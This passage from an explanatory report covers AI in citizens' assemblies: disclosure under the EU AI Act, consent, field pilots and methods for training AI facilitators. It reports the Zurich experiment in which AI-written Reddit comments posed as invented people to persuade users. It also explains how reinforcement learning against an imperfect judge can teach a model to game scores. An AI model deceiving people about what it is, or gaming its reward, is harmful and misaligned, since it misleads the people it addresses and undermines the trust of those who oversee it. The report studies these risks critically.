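| What it wrote | The sentences of the final report that began as AI text | Tell the members' words from the software's |

The council needs the last item most, because it takes the report seriously as the work of citizens. But authorship can be hard to determine. If the AI drafts "The lane should open in stages" and members change "stages" to "two stages", both wrote part of the sentence. The report could use one mark for AI text that members left alone and another for AI text they edited. Members may also take an idea from an AI summary and put it in their own words, so the report should also describe what the AI did earlier in the process.

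### The secret experiment on r/changemyview

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written comments there from several accounts without telling anyone on the forum. According to The Decoder, the accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months and received 137 deltas, or about one for every 13 comments.

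Some accounts also had invented identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. People who replied to these accounts therefore wrongly believed that they were talking to a person and that the person had lived through what the account described.

The researchers said that disclosure "would have rendered the study unfeasible" and that they had checked every comment for harm. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but thought the subject was important enough to justify it. Administrata's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, a copy of a 404 Media report, quotes their draft paper's claim that the AI "substantially surpassed human performance". PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* puts the claimed advantage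 at three to six times. However, a delta only records that someone said their opinion had changed, not whether the change lasted.

The moderators told the forum about the experiment in April 2025. They also complained to the university and asked it to block publication. The university's ethics commission formally warned the lead researcher but declined to stop the paper, because it considered the findings important and the risks minimal. The university later promised to investigate and to review how it assesses such studies, and the researchers decided not to publish, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025). Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action, as 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted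 Secret AI Experiment* reports.

The researchers faced a real problem, since people who know a comment comes from an AI may react to it differently. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on anyone. This method avoids deceiving people, but it can't show how they respond in a live argument.

The organisers of an assembly have no excuse for hiding that a facilitator is an AI, because it can do its job without members mistaking it for a person. Researchers who want to study an assembly can announce that some tables will have an AI and others won't, and then compare the tables.

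Hiding an AI's involvement can also damage a forum after it ends. Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, asked whether people on r/changemyview would still trust that they weren't talking to bots. If members of an assembly discovered a hidden AI at one table, they would have reason to suspect there were others. A council that disliked the assembly's recommendations would also have a good excuse to ignore them.

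### What a label does to an argument

Labeling the Zurich comments as AI-generated might not have made them less persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested such labels on messages about public policies. Some participants read that an AI had written the message, some read that a person had, and some learned nothing about the author. The messages shifted opinions by an average of 9.74 percentage points. Of the participants who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they would share it.

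Other experiments have found that labels matter. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, describes one in which people found an argument less persuasive when it was labeled as written by an AI, especially compared with one labeled as written by a human expert. In another, people thought less of an adviser once they knew it was an AI, but they rated its advice just as highly and were just as willing to use it.

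A label may change what people think of the source more than what they end up believing. Someone can call an argument weak and still be persuaded by it. This would explain part of the disagreement between the experiments, although they also used different topics and models.

Labelling a fair summary as AI-written probably won't stop assembly members from using it, but a slanted summary may also be just as persuasive with the label. Organisers therefore still need rules about what the AI may say. These experiments tested written messages, so the effect of labelling an AI facilitator that members talk to for days is unknown.

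### What EU law requires

The European Union's main disclosure rules for AI are in Article 50 of its AI Act. Some apply to providers, which develop a system or offer it under their own name, and others to deployers, which use it. An operator that buys a discussion tool for an assembly is a deployer, while a city that builds and runs its own tool is both.

| Duty under Article 50 | Who must do it | Where it could apply in an assembly |
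|---|---|---|
| Inform people that they are interacting with an AI | Provider | An AI facilitator that talks to members |
| Put a machine-readable mark on AI-generated content and make it detectable | Provider | AI-written summaries and draft statements |
| Inform people about emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Deployer | A tool that tries to detect members' emotions |
| Label deepfakes, and AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | The published report, with an important exception |

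Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act that July, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to meet the marking duty, and since that date has passed, all four duties now apply. It also postponed the rules for many high-risk AI systems until December 2027, but Article 50 covers a system whether or not it is high-risk.

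The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how to comply. They are the most detailed official interpretation of the law so far, but they aren't binding, and the Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) deferred their formal adoption until translations were ready.

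Under the guidelines, people must get a clear notice by the time they first interact with the AI. It isn't enough to mention the AI in the terms and conditions, call it an "assistant", or state that a website's services use AI. One prominent notice is usually enough, with reminders in riskier settings. The AI must also say what it is if someone asks. An AI agent must also disclose whom it acts for, and this would apply to an AI delegate that speaks to members.

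Providers can skip the notice if it is obvious that people are dealing with an AI, but the European Commission wants this exception to apply only when there is almost no doubt. An assembly recruits from the whole population, including people who have never used a chatbot, so organisers shouldn't rely on this exception. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower maximum for small firms.

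#### What Article 50 leaves out

Article 50's duty to announce an AI covers only direct interaction. If an AI privately suggests questions that a human facilitator reads out, members probably have no right to be told, even though the AI could be choosing what their table discusses. This is because the guidelines exclude similar tools that help customer service staff talk to the public.

The guidelines also exclude transcription and translation tools from this duty, so software could record a whole table's discussion without an Article 50 notice. EU data protection law still requires organisers to tell people how their personal data is used.

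The exception for published text is the most important one for an assembly, because it lets the operator publish an AI-written report without a label if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The review has to deal with the substance and include fact-checking, so correcting the spelling doesn't count. If an AI makes substantive changes after the review, the exception no longer applies.

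This makes sense for a newspaper, whose readers mainly need someone to answer for mistakes. The council also needs to know whether members wrote the recommendations themselves. Drafts shared only among members probably don't need a visible label either, since the guidelines don't count text as published if only a closed group can read it. The machine-readable mark won't help someone reading a printed copy.

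The Act also excludes AI systems that researchers develop and use solely for science. The European Commission gives the example of a study that tests whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation. An experiment like the one on r/changemyview might therefore be exempt from Article 50 even now, although research ethics and data protection rules would still apply. A pilot assembly that also advises a real council shouldn't qualify for the exclusion, because research isn't its only purpose.

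Article 50 of the EU AI Act does not require organisers to tell members what instructions the AI has or who pays for it, and it does not give members a right to refuse the tool. Organisers could comply with it and tell members little more than that an AI is present.

### Whether disclosure keeps people away

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 people chosen to represent the German population. Each person read descriptions of six tasks in a deliberative forum, such as summarising arguments or checking facts. The researchers randomly assigned three tasks to an AI and three to people, then asked respondents how interested they would be in taking part and how good they expected the discussion to be.

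Interest averaged about 4 points overall and was 0.30 points lower when an AI did the task. Expected quality was 0.29 points lower. Both drops are modest, and individual answers on interest varied far more, with a standard deviation of about 2 points. Respondents were especially wary of AI for summarising and organising arguments, which many specialists consider its most promising use. They were about as comfortable with AI fact-checkers as with human ones.

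The average drop came mostly from sceptics, while people who saw large benefits in AI, or few risks, treated the two versions much alike.

The study measured expectations, because respondents read descriptions of an AI facilitator but never used one or saw its writing. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, contrasts this with the Habermas Machine experiments, in which people responded well to real AI statements. But those people had already agreed to take part, so their reactions can't show who would have declined. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch accept that experience might make people more favourable, but add that most people invited won't have any, so first impressions matter for recruitment. Even so, stated interest is only a rough guide to who would turn up.

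An assembly could end up with too few AI sceptics without anyone noticing. Suppose 40% of a city's residents distrust AI and accept invitations half as often as everyone else, which is a much bigger gap than the German study can establish. They would then make up only 25% of volunteers. Quotas for age, gender and education might not correct this, because the divide doesn't follow those traits. The shortage of sceptics would matter most in an assembly about AI.

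#### Why hiding the AI doesn't solve this

Organisers should tell people about the AI before they agree to take part. If organisers waited until the first morning, more sceptics would come, but only because they didn't know what they were agreeing to. By then, these participants would have arranged childcare or time off work, and would lose their place and perhaps their payment if they left, so their agreement to the AI wouldn't mean much.

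It is better for the invitation to mention both the AI and the option to take part without it: "We plan to use AI to take notes and help run discussions. You can take part without it." Some people who would refuse to join an AI-run assembly might accept this invitation. Nobody has tested that wording, but organisers could send it to a random half of the invited households, send the other half a plainer notice that also mentions the AI, and compare who volunteers. They could also ask volunteers how they feel about AI and, if enough sceptics apply, include those attitudes in the selection quotas.

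### Consent, opting out and a vote

Members should be able to accept or refuse each use of AI separately. A member might be happy for software to transcribe her words but not want an AI voice at her table. A single signature for everything would force her to accept both or neither. Refusing must not reduce a member's payment, speaking time or votes.

One person can easily opt out of a private reflection tool while others use it. Opting out is much harder when the whole table shares a microphone or a facilitator. If organizers remove the AI from any table where someone objects, a few objections can affect many tables. For example, if 15 of 150 members object and sit at random among 20 tables, on average about 11 tables would have at least one objector and need a human facilitator.

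Organisers should keep the tables mixed and pay for enough human facilitators. Seating all 15 together at two tables would be much cheaper, but these members would hear mostly from people who share their distrust, and the other tables would lose their perspective. If organisers can't afford enough facilitators, they could limit the AI to tasks that are easier to do without, such as writing a first draft of each table's notes.

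A member can't opt out of AI completely by her own choice, because even at a table without it she will still read AI summaries from other tables and vote on recommendations that those summaries influenced. The whole assembly therefore has to decide about the tools it shares, though each member can decide what happens to her own voice and words.

A vote lets members decide whether to use an AI facilitator, in keeping with the facilitators' code. Members should first see a demonstration that includes the AI getting something wrong, then vote by secret ballot. Requiring 80% support, as for recommendations, would be reasonable because a bare majority shouldn't impose a new kind of facilitator on everyone else. If the vote falls short, people should facilitate instead. Members should also be able to call another vote after a day of using the tool.

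There are good objections to letting members vote on the use of AI tools on the first morning. The vote takes time, and people who stayed away because of the AI can't take part. Members know little about AI at that point, but they can judge a tool they have just seen. They also have no real choice if the operator has no human facilitators ready, but the operator can limit the vote to tools it is prepared to do without.

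Even if an assembly votes to allow recording, each member still has the right to refuse to be recorded. Members can also change their minds later, but organisers should tell them honestly what that can undo. Organisers can delete a member's recording, but they can't remove its influence from a summary that the other members have already discussed.

### A model notice

The European Commission warns that people stop noticing disclosures when they see too many. An assembly can avoid this with one short notice that someone reads aloud before the AI is switched on. Members get a printed copy in their own language, with the AI's full instructions on the back.

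> **AI at this assembly**
>
> We would like to use an AI system at your table. It is a computer program, not a person. It would invite people to speak and write a summary of your discussion. It should not take sides, and it has no vote. The system uses Model Y, made by Company X, and the council pays for it. The assembly's operator controls it and wrote the instructions on the back of this page. We will tell you if those instructions change. The system records and transcribes what you say. Only the operator and Company X can access the recording, and Company X may not use it to train AI. We will delete it 30 days after the final report. The AI makes mistakes, and you can correct what it writes about you before anyone else uses it. The final report will show which sentences the AI drafted. After a demonstration, you will vote in secret on whether to use it. Even if most members say yes, you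 can say no, now or later, without giving a reason. A person will then run your table, and your payment and vote will stay the same. Maria at the welcome desk can answer questions or help you opt out.

Organisers would have to change any sentence in the notice that they can't honour. The promise about training, for example, needs a clause in the contract with Company X. If the AI speaks aloud, it should also introduce itself as an AI at the start of each session, for anyone who missed or has forgotten the notice.

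The public and the council need a shorter version on the first page of the final report:

> Members wrote and voted on every recommendation. An AI system summarised the table discussions and drafted the background sections marked in grey, which members then edited. Of 150 members, 131 voted to use the system and six chose to take part without it. The council paid for the system, and the operator controlled it. Its instructions are in the annex.

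## What real assemblies found when they used AI

Organisers of several real forums have tried AI, some of them over many days and with a public body waiting for the result. Such pilots can reveal problems that a ten-minute laboratory discussion can't, such as members losing patience with a tool on the third day. But organisers rarely have a comparison without the AI. Researchers in Finland made a partial comparison by leaving the AI out for a day.

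### Finland: blander questions for the experts

*Tekoäly puntaroivan kansalaiskeskustelun tukena* (Jäske, Leino and colleagues, 2025) describes an assembly about household energy use that researchers ran in January and February 2025. Its 54 members met for two days online and four in Helsinki, then sent a joint statement to two ministries. The members had already agreed to take part when the organisers told them about the AI at the first meeting.

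The researchers used ChatGPT (GPT-4o) to condense a government climate plan for the information pack. They asked for 700 to 1,000 words, but the first summary was about 300 words long and covered the plan's themes rather haphazardly. They revised the instructions, chose a version of about 500 words, and added missing details themselves.

Using ChatGPT to prepare members' questions for the experts caused more trouble. On the first day, ChatGPT reduced the questions from all the tables to nine. On the second, each table chose its own questions without AI. On the third, ChatGPT again wrote nine questions for the whole assembly, this time on energy poverty. For the next topic, energy advice, it reduced each table's questions to two. Members could decide which to ask first but couldn't change the wording.

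Members rated each day's questions from 0 to 10:

| Quality of the questions | Day 1, with AI | Day 2, without AI | Day 3, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 7.0 | 7.7 | 5.9 |
| Relevant | 7.8 | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| Useful | 7.9 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| Understandable | 8.2 | 5.4 | 4.7 |

The day without AI looks better than the third day on all four measures, but worse than the first day on three of them. The topics also changed from day to day, and the first meeting was online. Jäske and colleagues suggest that general questions suited the first day, when members were learning how the energy system works, but not the narrower topics that followed. The novelty of the AI may have worn off too. These ratings therefore can't show whether ChatGPT improved the questions.

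The researchers noticed that ChatGPT's first list of questions left out those that challenged an expert's main message, such as whether Finland had to belong to the electricity exchange and what would happen if it left. ChatGPT also dropped questions that began with "why". On the third day, it gave nearly every table the same questions about energy advice, so members heard a narrow range of answers. After the day without AI, by contrast, the experts told the organisers that members had put them in a tight spot.

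The instructions probably contributed to this. ChatGPT was told to list the main themes that recurred in the questions, then write the questions that best reflected what members needed to know. A hard question from only one table was therefore unlikely to be included.

The moderators, who facilitated the tables, reacted more strongly than the members. Their average rating of the AI's usefulness fell from 8.2 after the first day to 3.6 after the third, then recovered to 6.1 by the end. Members' ratings fell from 6.9 to 5.8, then went back up to 6.7. A survey taken only at the end would not have shown these drops. By then, members were about evenly balanced on whether future assemblies should use AI more or less.

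#### Help with the joint statement

ChatGPT was more successful with the statement, perhaps because members could change what it wrote. Between meetings, the organisers had it condense 27 draft facts about the energy system into no more than ten. Members revised these and voted to keep eight, and a fact-check found only one that needed correcting. ChatGPT also sorted more than 120 draft recommendations under headings. Members merged and rewrote the recommendations, chose 22 by vote and adopted the whole statement unanimously.

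Moderators thought the sorting made it easier to combine recommendations and remove duplicates, though one warned that interesting details might get lost. Revising the condensed facts took more time than the organisers had allowed. It was especially hard online, where each moderator had to type the changes, share a screen and run the discussion at the same time. The evidence that AI saved time overall comes from moderators' impressions.

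The published statement says that members wrote all of it and that AI grouped the draft facts. It doesn't mention that ChatGPT also condensed those facts before members revised them. According to the moderators, some members were unclear about how the organisers were using AI, even though the organisers had explained it at the start.

### Esch-sur-Alzette: seven languages and a phone on each table

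The assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, met seven times between March and June 2026 to discuss how public and social spaces could strengthen community life. It had about 40 members, some of whom withdrew. *Recommendations & final report* (Anton and Thielen, 2026) lists three AI tools: Dembrane for transcribing and analysing the discussions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for help with structuring documents and drafting text, and DeepL for translation. The facilitators reviewed everything these tools produced.

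DemocracyNext's *Lessons from Esch-sur-Alzette's first tech-supported, multilingual citizens' assembly* (2026) describes how the assembly used AI in its table discussions. A phone on each table ran Dembrane, which transcribed the conversation without identifying the speakers. Members could pause it to speak off the record. After each discussion, members and facilitators checked the AI's analysis together and corrected any errors. Dembrane could then translate the result for the other tables. One facilitator who spoke no French used these translations to follow the French-speaking groups.

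Leaving out speakers' names protects people who say something personal, but it makes it harder for a member to find her own remark and check that it was kept.

The technology didn't solve the organisers' biggest difficulty, which was getting members to talk across languages. They had planned to mix languages at each table, with facilitators and members interpreting for one another. Constant interpretation slowed the conversation and made some people hesitant to speak, so after the first session the facilitators grouped members mostly by language. Translation apps helped when someone was stuck for a word, but they were sometimes slow too. Members could read what other language groups had concluded, but this didn't replace arguing with them.

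The two accounts come mostly from people with a stake in the assembly. Thielen was its lead facilitator, and DemocracyNext helped design it. DemocracyNext wrote its account before the assembly finished, and its claim that Dembrane eased the facilitators' workload is based on the facilitators' own experience. A co-founder of Dembrane was also in the room to keep the tables connected, which is help most assemblies won't have. The University of Luxembourg's independent evaluation could provide stronger evidence, particularly if it compares the transcripts with what people said in each language.

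Anton and Thielen say that the recommendations still came mainly from worksheets, cards and members' own presentations, and that the AI's synthesis was an extra check. This limits the damage a bad summary could do, but it also means that good recommendations from Esch wouldn't show that the AI had helped.

### Deschutes County: summaries two weeks later

An assembly in Deschutes County, Oregon, used AI to remind members of their own discussions. In 2024, a cross-section of 30 residents met over two weekends to recommend ways to reduce youth homelessness. They agreed to let researchers record their small-group conversations. MIT Center for Constructive Communication's *CCC and DemNext take the first step towards developing a more transparent* (2024) presents this as a first for an assembly.

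When members returned for the second weekend, they saw AI summaries of their discussions from two weeks earlier. They could also see what the other groups had discussed, which facilitators' handwritten notes had captured imperfectly. The MIT researchers planned to study how ideas had developed and which facilitation methods worked best. In their account, they don't say who, if anyone, checked the summaries, or assess whether the summaries were accurate or changed the second weekend's discussion.

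The Deschutes Civic Assembly says that its recommendations are in members' own words, apart from some explanatory text, and that staff did not edit them. This rule is stricter than Finland's, but it covers only the final wording, not how the summaries may have influenced what members discussed.

### Bowling Green: sorting 3,940 ideas

The consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, was far larger, but it wasn't an assembly. Anyone in the surrounding county could post ideas for the area's next 25 years and vote on other people's. Nobody picked participants by lottery or brought them together to discuss the ideas. The consultation ran from 14 February to 17 March 2025, according to Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents ideas*. *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age*, by Jigsaw, the Google unit that supplied the AI, reports 3,940 ideas, nearly 8,000 participants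 and more than a million votes.

People voted on Pol.is. Once voting closed, Jigsaw's Sensemaker tool, which uses Google's Gemini models, sorted the ideas into topics, summarised them and highlighted where people agreed or were divided. The design studio Polygraph used the tool to produce an interactive public report.

A million votes is about 125 per participant, so the average person judged only about 3% of the ideas. For almost everyone, the AI's report was the only practical way to learn what the rest contained. This makes the tool useful, but it also means few readers could tell if the report left something out.

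Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* reports that the tool saved an average of 28 days of analysis and writing, and that 83% of residents surveyed expected the report to lead to a better plan. The time saved is a real benefit, although the figure comes from the company that sells the technology. The survey result reflects residents' hopes, since they couldn't yet know how the plan would turn out. Neither figure measures whether the report treated unusual ideas fairly.

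A smaller event in Taiwan, a workshop on AI regulation in December 2024, used a similar method to prepare a discussion. Organisers used ChatGPT to describe groups of people with different opinions, based on earlier Pol.is votes. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) explains that the organisers showed participants these descriptions to justify the choice of statements for discussion. One statement was about whether AI companies should disclose their algorithms and data, and 53% of participants changed their position on it. They had also discussed it at the event, so the change can't be credited to ChatGPT's descriptions.

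### A chatbot for questions between sessions

Experts usually speak to an assembly for an hour and leave, but members continue to have questions. *Testing an AI Chatbot in a Citizens’ Assembly* (Blank, 2026) describes a chatbot that researchers at the University of Wuppertal built to answer these questions. They tested it in an assembly on how to encourage democratic participation, held in a mid-sized municipality in North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany. The researchers loaded the experts' information into a database, and members could ask the chatbot about it whenever they liked.

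Limiting a chatbot to the experts' material should make invented answers less likely, though Blank still treats them as a risk. The chatbot would also lack anything the experts had left out. And if each member asks alone, nobody else is there to notice a wrong answer.

Blank's evaluation combines observation of the whole assembly, interviews, and surveys before, during and after it. The public abstract describes these methods but gives no findings, so the pilot isn't yet evidence for or against chatbots. Even with findings, some effects will be hard to establish because members chose whether to use the chatbot, and those who used it most may have been the most engaged to begin with.

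### An assistant that sharpened proposals

Members often make sensible but vague proposals. In *Enhancing structured democratic dialogues*, Laouris, Kovacevic and Hallside (2026) tested an assistant meant to make such proposals more specific. In autumn 2023, 18 experts, rather than a cross-section of the public, met online to discuss how humanity could protect itself from the harms of AI, and 12 of them agreed to try the assistant.

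For each of the 12, GPT-4 rewrote one proposal to make it more specific, measurable and relevant, to make it easier to assign to someone, and to give it a time limit. The proposals' authors could then accept, edit or ignore the new versions. In several cases GPT-4 had dropped the original explanation, and the authors had to put it back. Laouris and colleagues attribute these omissions to their instructions, which never told the model to keep the explanation.

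Five of the 12 said the assistant had improved their proposal "not at all" or only "somewhat", while seven gave it a higher rating. Eleven rated it highly for making proposals more measurable, but half said it hadn't made theirs any more specific.

Laouris and colleagues describe about a third of participants as sceptical, but say that even these participants endorsed organisers' use of AI revisions. The survey can't support the second claim, because its question about how people would consider using ChatGPT in future had no option for those who would rather not use it. The two options were to use it themselves or to have the organisers use it and let them approve the result. Seven chose the organisers and five chose to do it themselves.

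Making a proposal more measurable may also change what its author meant. Suppose Denise, from the bus-lane group, writes, "Move the taxi bay round the corner," and the assistant returns, "The transport department should move the bay within six months." The new version is easier for a council to act on, but Denise never mentioned six months, and she might want the bay moved before the lane opens. Laouris and colleagues suggest that a later version of the assistant could ask authors questions such as when the change should happen, which would let Denise supply the deadline herself.

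### Whether energy leaves the room

DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* quotes practitioners who noticed an "instant lacklustreness" in groups when AI took over sense-making, the work of sorting ideas and deciding what they mean together. Zakia Elvang, of the Danish organisation We Do Democracy, compares the effect to a layer of plastic wrap between participants and the encounter.

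This evidence is weak because it consists of a few remarks, at least one from a practitioners' meeting in May 2026, with no count of how many sessions lost energy and how many didn't. The speakers are experienced observers of groups, but they also do the work that AI might replace. A group may also lose energy for other reasons, such as a long day or a dull text.

The Finnish pilot offers some indirect support. Members and moderators were least happy with the AI on the day it chose questions that members couldn't edit. Ratings recovered once members began revising the AI's drafts themselves. This suggests that members having no say over the result may be a bigger problem than AI sorting ideas. One moderator wondered whether people would take less care over their writing if they thought of it as raw material for an AI, but added that no member had said so. The Finnish surveys covered usefulness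 and quality, however, not energy.

Organisers could easily test the practitioners' claim by randomly assigning half the tables to sort their own ideas and the other half to revise an AI's sorting. Observers could record how many people spoke, and organisers could survey members a week later on what their table had concluded and whether it felt like their own work.

### What the pilots measured

The pilots are easiest to compare by the AI's task, because a result for one task says little about another.

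| AI's task | Where | Main evidence | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condensing questions for experts | Finland | Ratings by members and moderators, and questions that went missing | One day without AI, on other topics |
| Preparing facts and recommendations | Finland | Ratings and a fact-check | None |
| Summarising table discussions | Esch-sur-Alzette, Deschutes County | Organisers' accounts | None |
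| Sorting a public consultation | Bowling Green | Time saved, and residents' expectations | Work by hand |
| Answering members' questions | North Rhine-Westphalia | Surveys, interviews and observation, with findings to come | None described |
| Rewriting proposals | Online expert dialogue | Ratings by 12 authors | Each author's original text |

The only practical benefit anyone quantified was time saved in sorting consultation responses. The OECD gives a similar example from Cambridge in the UK, where an AI tool roughly halved the time staff needed to process residents' comments in 2024. For most other tasks, including the simulated stakeholders that Fulay and Roy tested in a student assembly, the evidence is whether people liked the AI or found it useful. None of the pilots showed that AI led to better recommendations. The clearest effect on what an assembly heard was the harmful loss of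 critical questions in Finland.

None of these pilots used an LLM to run a live discussion either, so the evidence on AI facilitators still comes mostly from laboratory experiments. The nearest field example is an older, simpler one from 2021, when 514 Chileans spent three days discussing policy priorities on Stanford's automated platform. The OECD describes how the platform worked but does not report whether it improved the discussions.

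The Finnish researchers have since designed a stronger test. *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes a randomised experiment from spring 2026 in which about 400 university students discussed the use of AI in higher education. In its four versions, AI helps participants learn about the topic, helps combine their views, does both, or does neither. This should separate the AI's effects from those of the discussion itself, although students talking about AI aren't a cross-section of the public. The researchers will judge the quality of the results by participants' ratings. Finding out whether the AI had again removed the awkward points would also require comparing what students said with what the AI kept.

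## Training an AI to behave this way

When ChatGPT handled members' questions badly, the Finnish researchers could do little except rewrite its instructions. Developers can also show a model examples of good facilitation, train it on outputs that people rated highly, or let it practise while another model scores it. Each of these methods takes more data and effort than the one before, and each can fail in a different way.

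### Written instructions

To write instructions for an AI, organisers only need someone who can describe good conduct and test the description in a few trial conversations. They need no training data, and they can read the instructions and change them overnight. But instructions tend to be vague about hard cases, like the rules that developers publish for their models.

One prompt in *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (2026) asks a model whether it would step in after the latest comment to encourage good behaviour. The examples include respectful disagreement and contributions that improve "the quality or direction of the conversation". A model can recognise respect fairly easily, but to judge direction it needs a view of where the conversation ought to go. In an argument about a bus lane, it might therefore encourage whichever side it finds more sensible.

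Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, had an LLM write instructions for an AI facilitator, using real conversations. The researchers first wrote instructions by hand for three tasks: an open discussion, a negotiation over money and a unanimous choice of charity. Groups of three, 432 people in all, did these tasks with an AI facilitator. The LLM then read the transcripts, the participants' ratings and the results, and turned the lessons into a list of rules. To test each revision, an LLM judge compared what a facilitator would do under the old and new rules at the same point in a recorded conversation, and picked the better response without knowing which rules had produced it.

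Many of the final 53 rules are more precise about when to act. The researchers had told the facilitator not to disrupt a productive discussion. Under the new rules, it must stay silent during rapid exchanges and wait after one member asks another a question. The new rules also cover what to do when someone leaves, which the researchers' instructions did not. The judge preferred responses based on the new rules 61.4% of the time.

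Another 462 people tried the new facilitator. It wrote 29% fewer words than the old one, and participants reported less friction (1.42 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.60). The share of groups that agreed on a valid split in the negotiation fell from 84.6% to 76.8%, though Liu and colleagues conclude that the new facilitator preserved the groups' results. The drop could be due to chance, or the quieter facilitator could have been less effective. The researchers also tested the two facilitators in separate studies, so the groups may have differed from the start.

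The main flaw in this method is that the judge considers one moment at a time. Silence may be the best choice at each of ten moments, but a facilitator that stays silent at all ten may leave a shy member out of the whole discussion.

### Examples from skilled facilitators

A developer can put a few examples of good facilitation into the instructions, or train the model on thousands. Either way, someone has to collect transcripts from skilled facilitators, with the consent of everyone in them. But a transcript shows only what a facilitator said. To teach a model when to stay silent, the developer would need facilitators to mark the moments when they chose not to speak.

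Putting a few examples in the prompt may make little difference. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes the predecessor of the Habermas Machine. Adding three examples to that model's prompt did not significantly increase how much people agreed with its group statements, though the examples came from an AI rather than from experts.

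A model trained on thousands of examples may learn to imitate the poor ones along with the good. Bakker and colleagues cite earlier research in which this made models worse at producing the result people wanted. Skilled facilitators also disagree about their goals. Mediators in some traditions try to empower each party, while those in others look for a deal that serves everyone's interests. A model that learns from both approaches may switch between them for no good reason, so organisers should choose examples from facilitators whose approach suits an assembly.

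### How the Habermas Machine learned from ratings

The Habermas Machine was trained on examples that it wrote itself and people rated. In the 2022 version, participants rated each group statement from 1 to 7 for quality and for how much they agreed with it. The model was then fine-tuned, or trained further, on statements with an average quality rating of at least 6. This stage ignored the agreement ratings so that the model would keep proposing a range of positions. The improved model wrote statements for new groups, and the process repeated.

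For the 2024 version, Tessler and colleagues used data from 2,473 people in 578 groups. They also trained a much smaller reward model on participants' rankings, which they first broke into pairs. If Denise ranks statement B above A and A above C, she has made three comparisons: B over A, B over C, and A over C. The reward model reads her opinion and a statement, and gives the statement a score, *r*. Training adjusts these scores until they predict people's comparisons as well as possible, using this formula:

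> Probability that Denise prefers B to A = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_B − *r*_A))

The probability is 50% if the two scores are equal, 73% if B's score is one point higher, and 95% if it is three points higher.

The designers then ran ablations, which are tests that remove one part of a system to see how much it matters. In their 2026 follow-up, Tessler and colleagues give most of the credit to the simulated election (the reward model and the voting rule together). In the 2022 results, by contrast, fine-tuning the writer increased agreement about three times as much as choosing among its statements did. The later system had more training data and combined rankings instead of scores, which might explain the change.

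If the election matters most, a developer could add a reward model and a voting rule to any capable LLM without training a new model to do the writing. The reward model would still need training on people's preferences. In 2024, the designers' small reward model did better than a much larger general-purpose model without that training, though newer models may have closed the gap.

Training an AI on people's ratings can teach it the wrong thing. Bakker and colleagues warn that people may call a statement high-quality because they agree with it, which could give confident or authoritative people more influence. In one reassuring test, they secretly left one or two members' opinions out of what the AI read. Those members agreed with the resulting statement less, by about half a point out of seven, but rated its quality about the same as everyone else did. So the AI was using what members had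 written, not just producing text that anyone would like.

### Reinforcement learning against a judge

In reinforcement learning, a model generates many responses, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to give the kinds that scored well. It can discover good responses that nobody demonstrated. But people can't rate the huge number of responses this takes, so developers usually have a reward model score them.

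*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* suggests adapting its evaluator, DeliberationJudge, for this purpose. Given a question, one person's opinion and a summary, DeliberationJudge predicts how that person would rate the summary for representativeness, informativeness, neutrality and use by policymakers. It was trained on 3,600 people's judgements.

On 900 others, DeliberationJudge's scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. The next best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a correlation of about 0.20. DeliberationJudge is also fast enough for reinforcement learning, at about 0.03 seconds per judgement.

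At a correlation of 0.48, DeliberationJudge's scores still contain a lot of error. Suppose an AI writes 16 summaries and keeps the one with the highest score. If scores and true quality both follow a bell curve, that summary's score will be about 1.77 standard deviations above average, but its true quality will be only about 0.85 above (0.48 × 1.77), so more than half of the apparent improvement is the judge's error.

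Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it searches much harder for high-scoring summaries and changes how the AI writes. If the judge gives high neutrality scores to summaries full of percentages, the AI will learn to add percentages, whether or not they are accurate. Its summaries will also become less like the ones the judge learned from, which will make the judge's scores less reliable.

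DeliberationJudge is less accurate on unfamiliar topics. Its correlations with people's ratings fell to between 0.05 and 0.23 on two such topics, phones in schools and flexible working. An assembly will usually discuss a topic that wasn't in the judge's training data. Developers can limit the effect of the judge's errors by stopping training early, keeping the AI close to its original behaviour and regularly asking people to rate the AI's new outputs.

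The Habermas Machine avoids much of this risk by only choosing among 16 statements. Bakker and colleagues preferred this method partly because earlier research had found it at least as good as reinforcement learning. The method also let them change the fairness rule without retraining the AI.

### Practice on simulated groups

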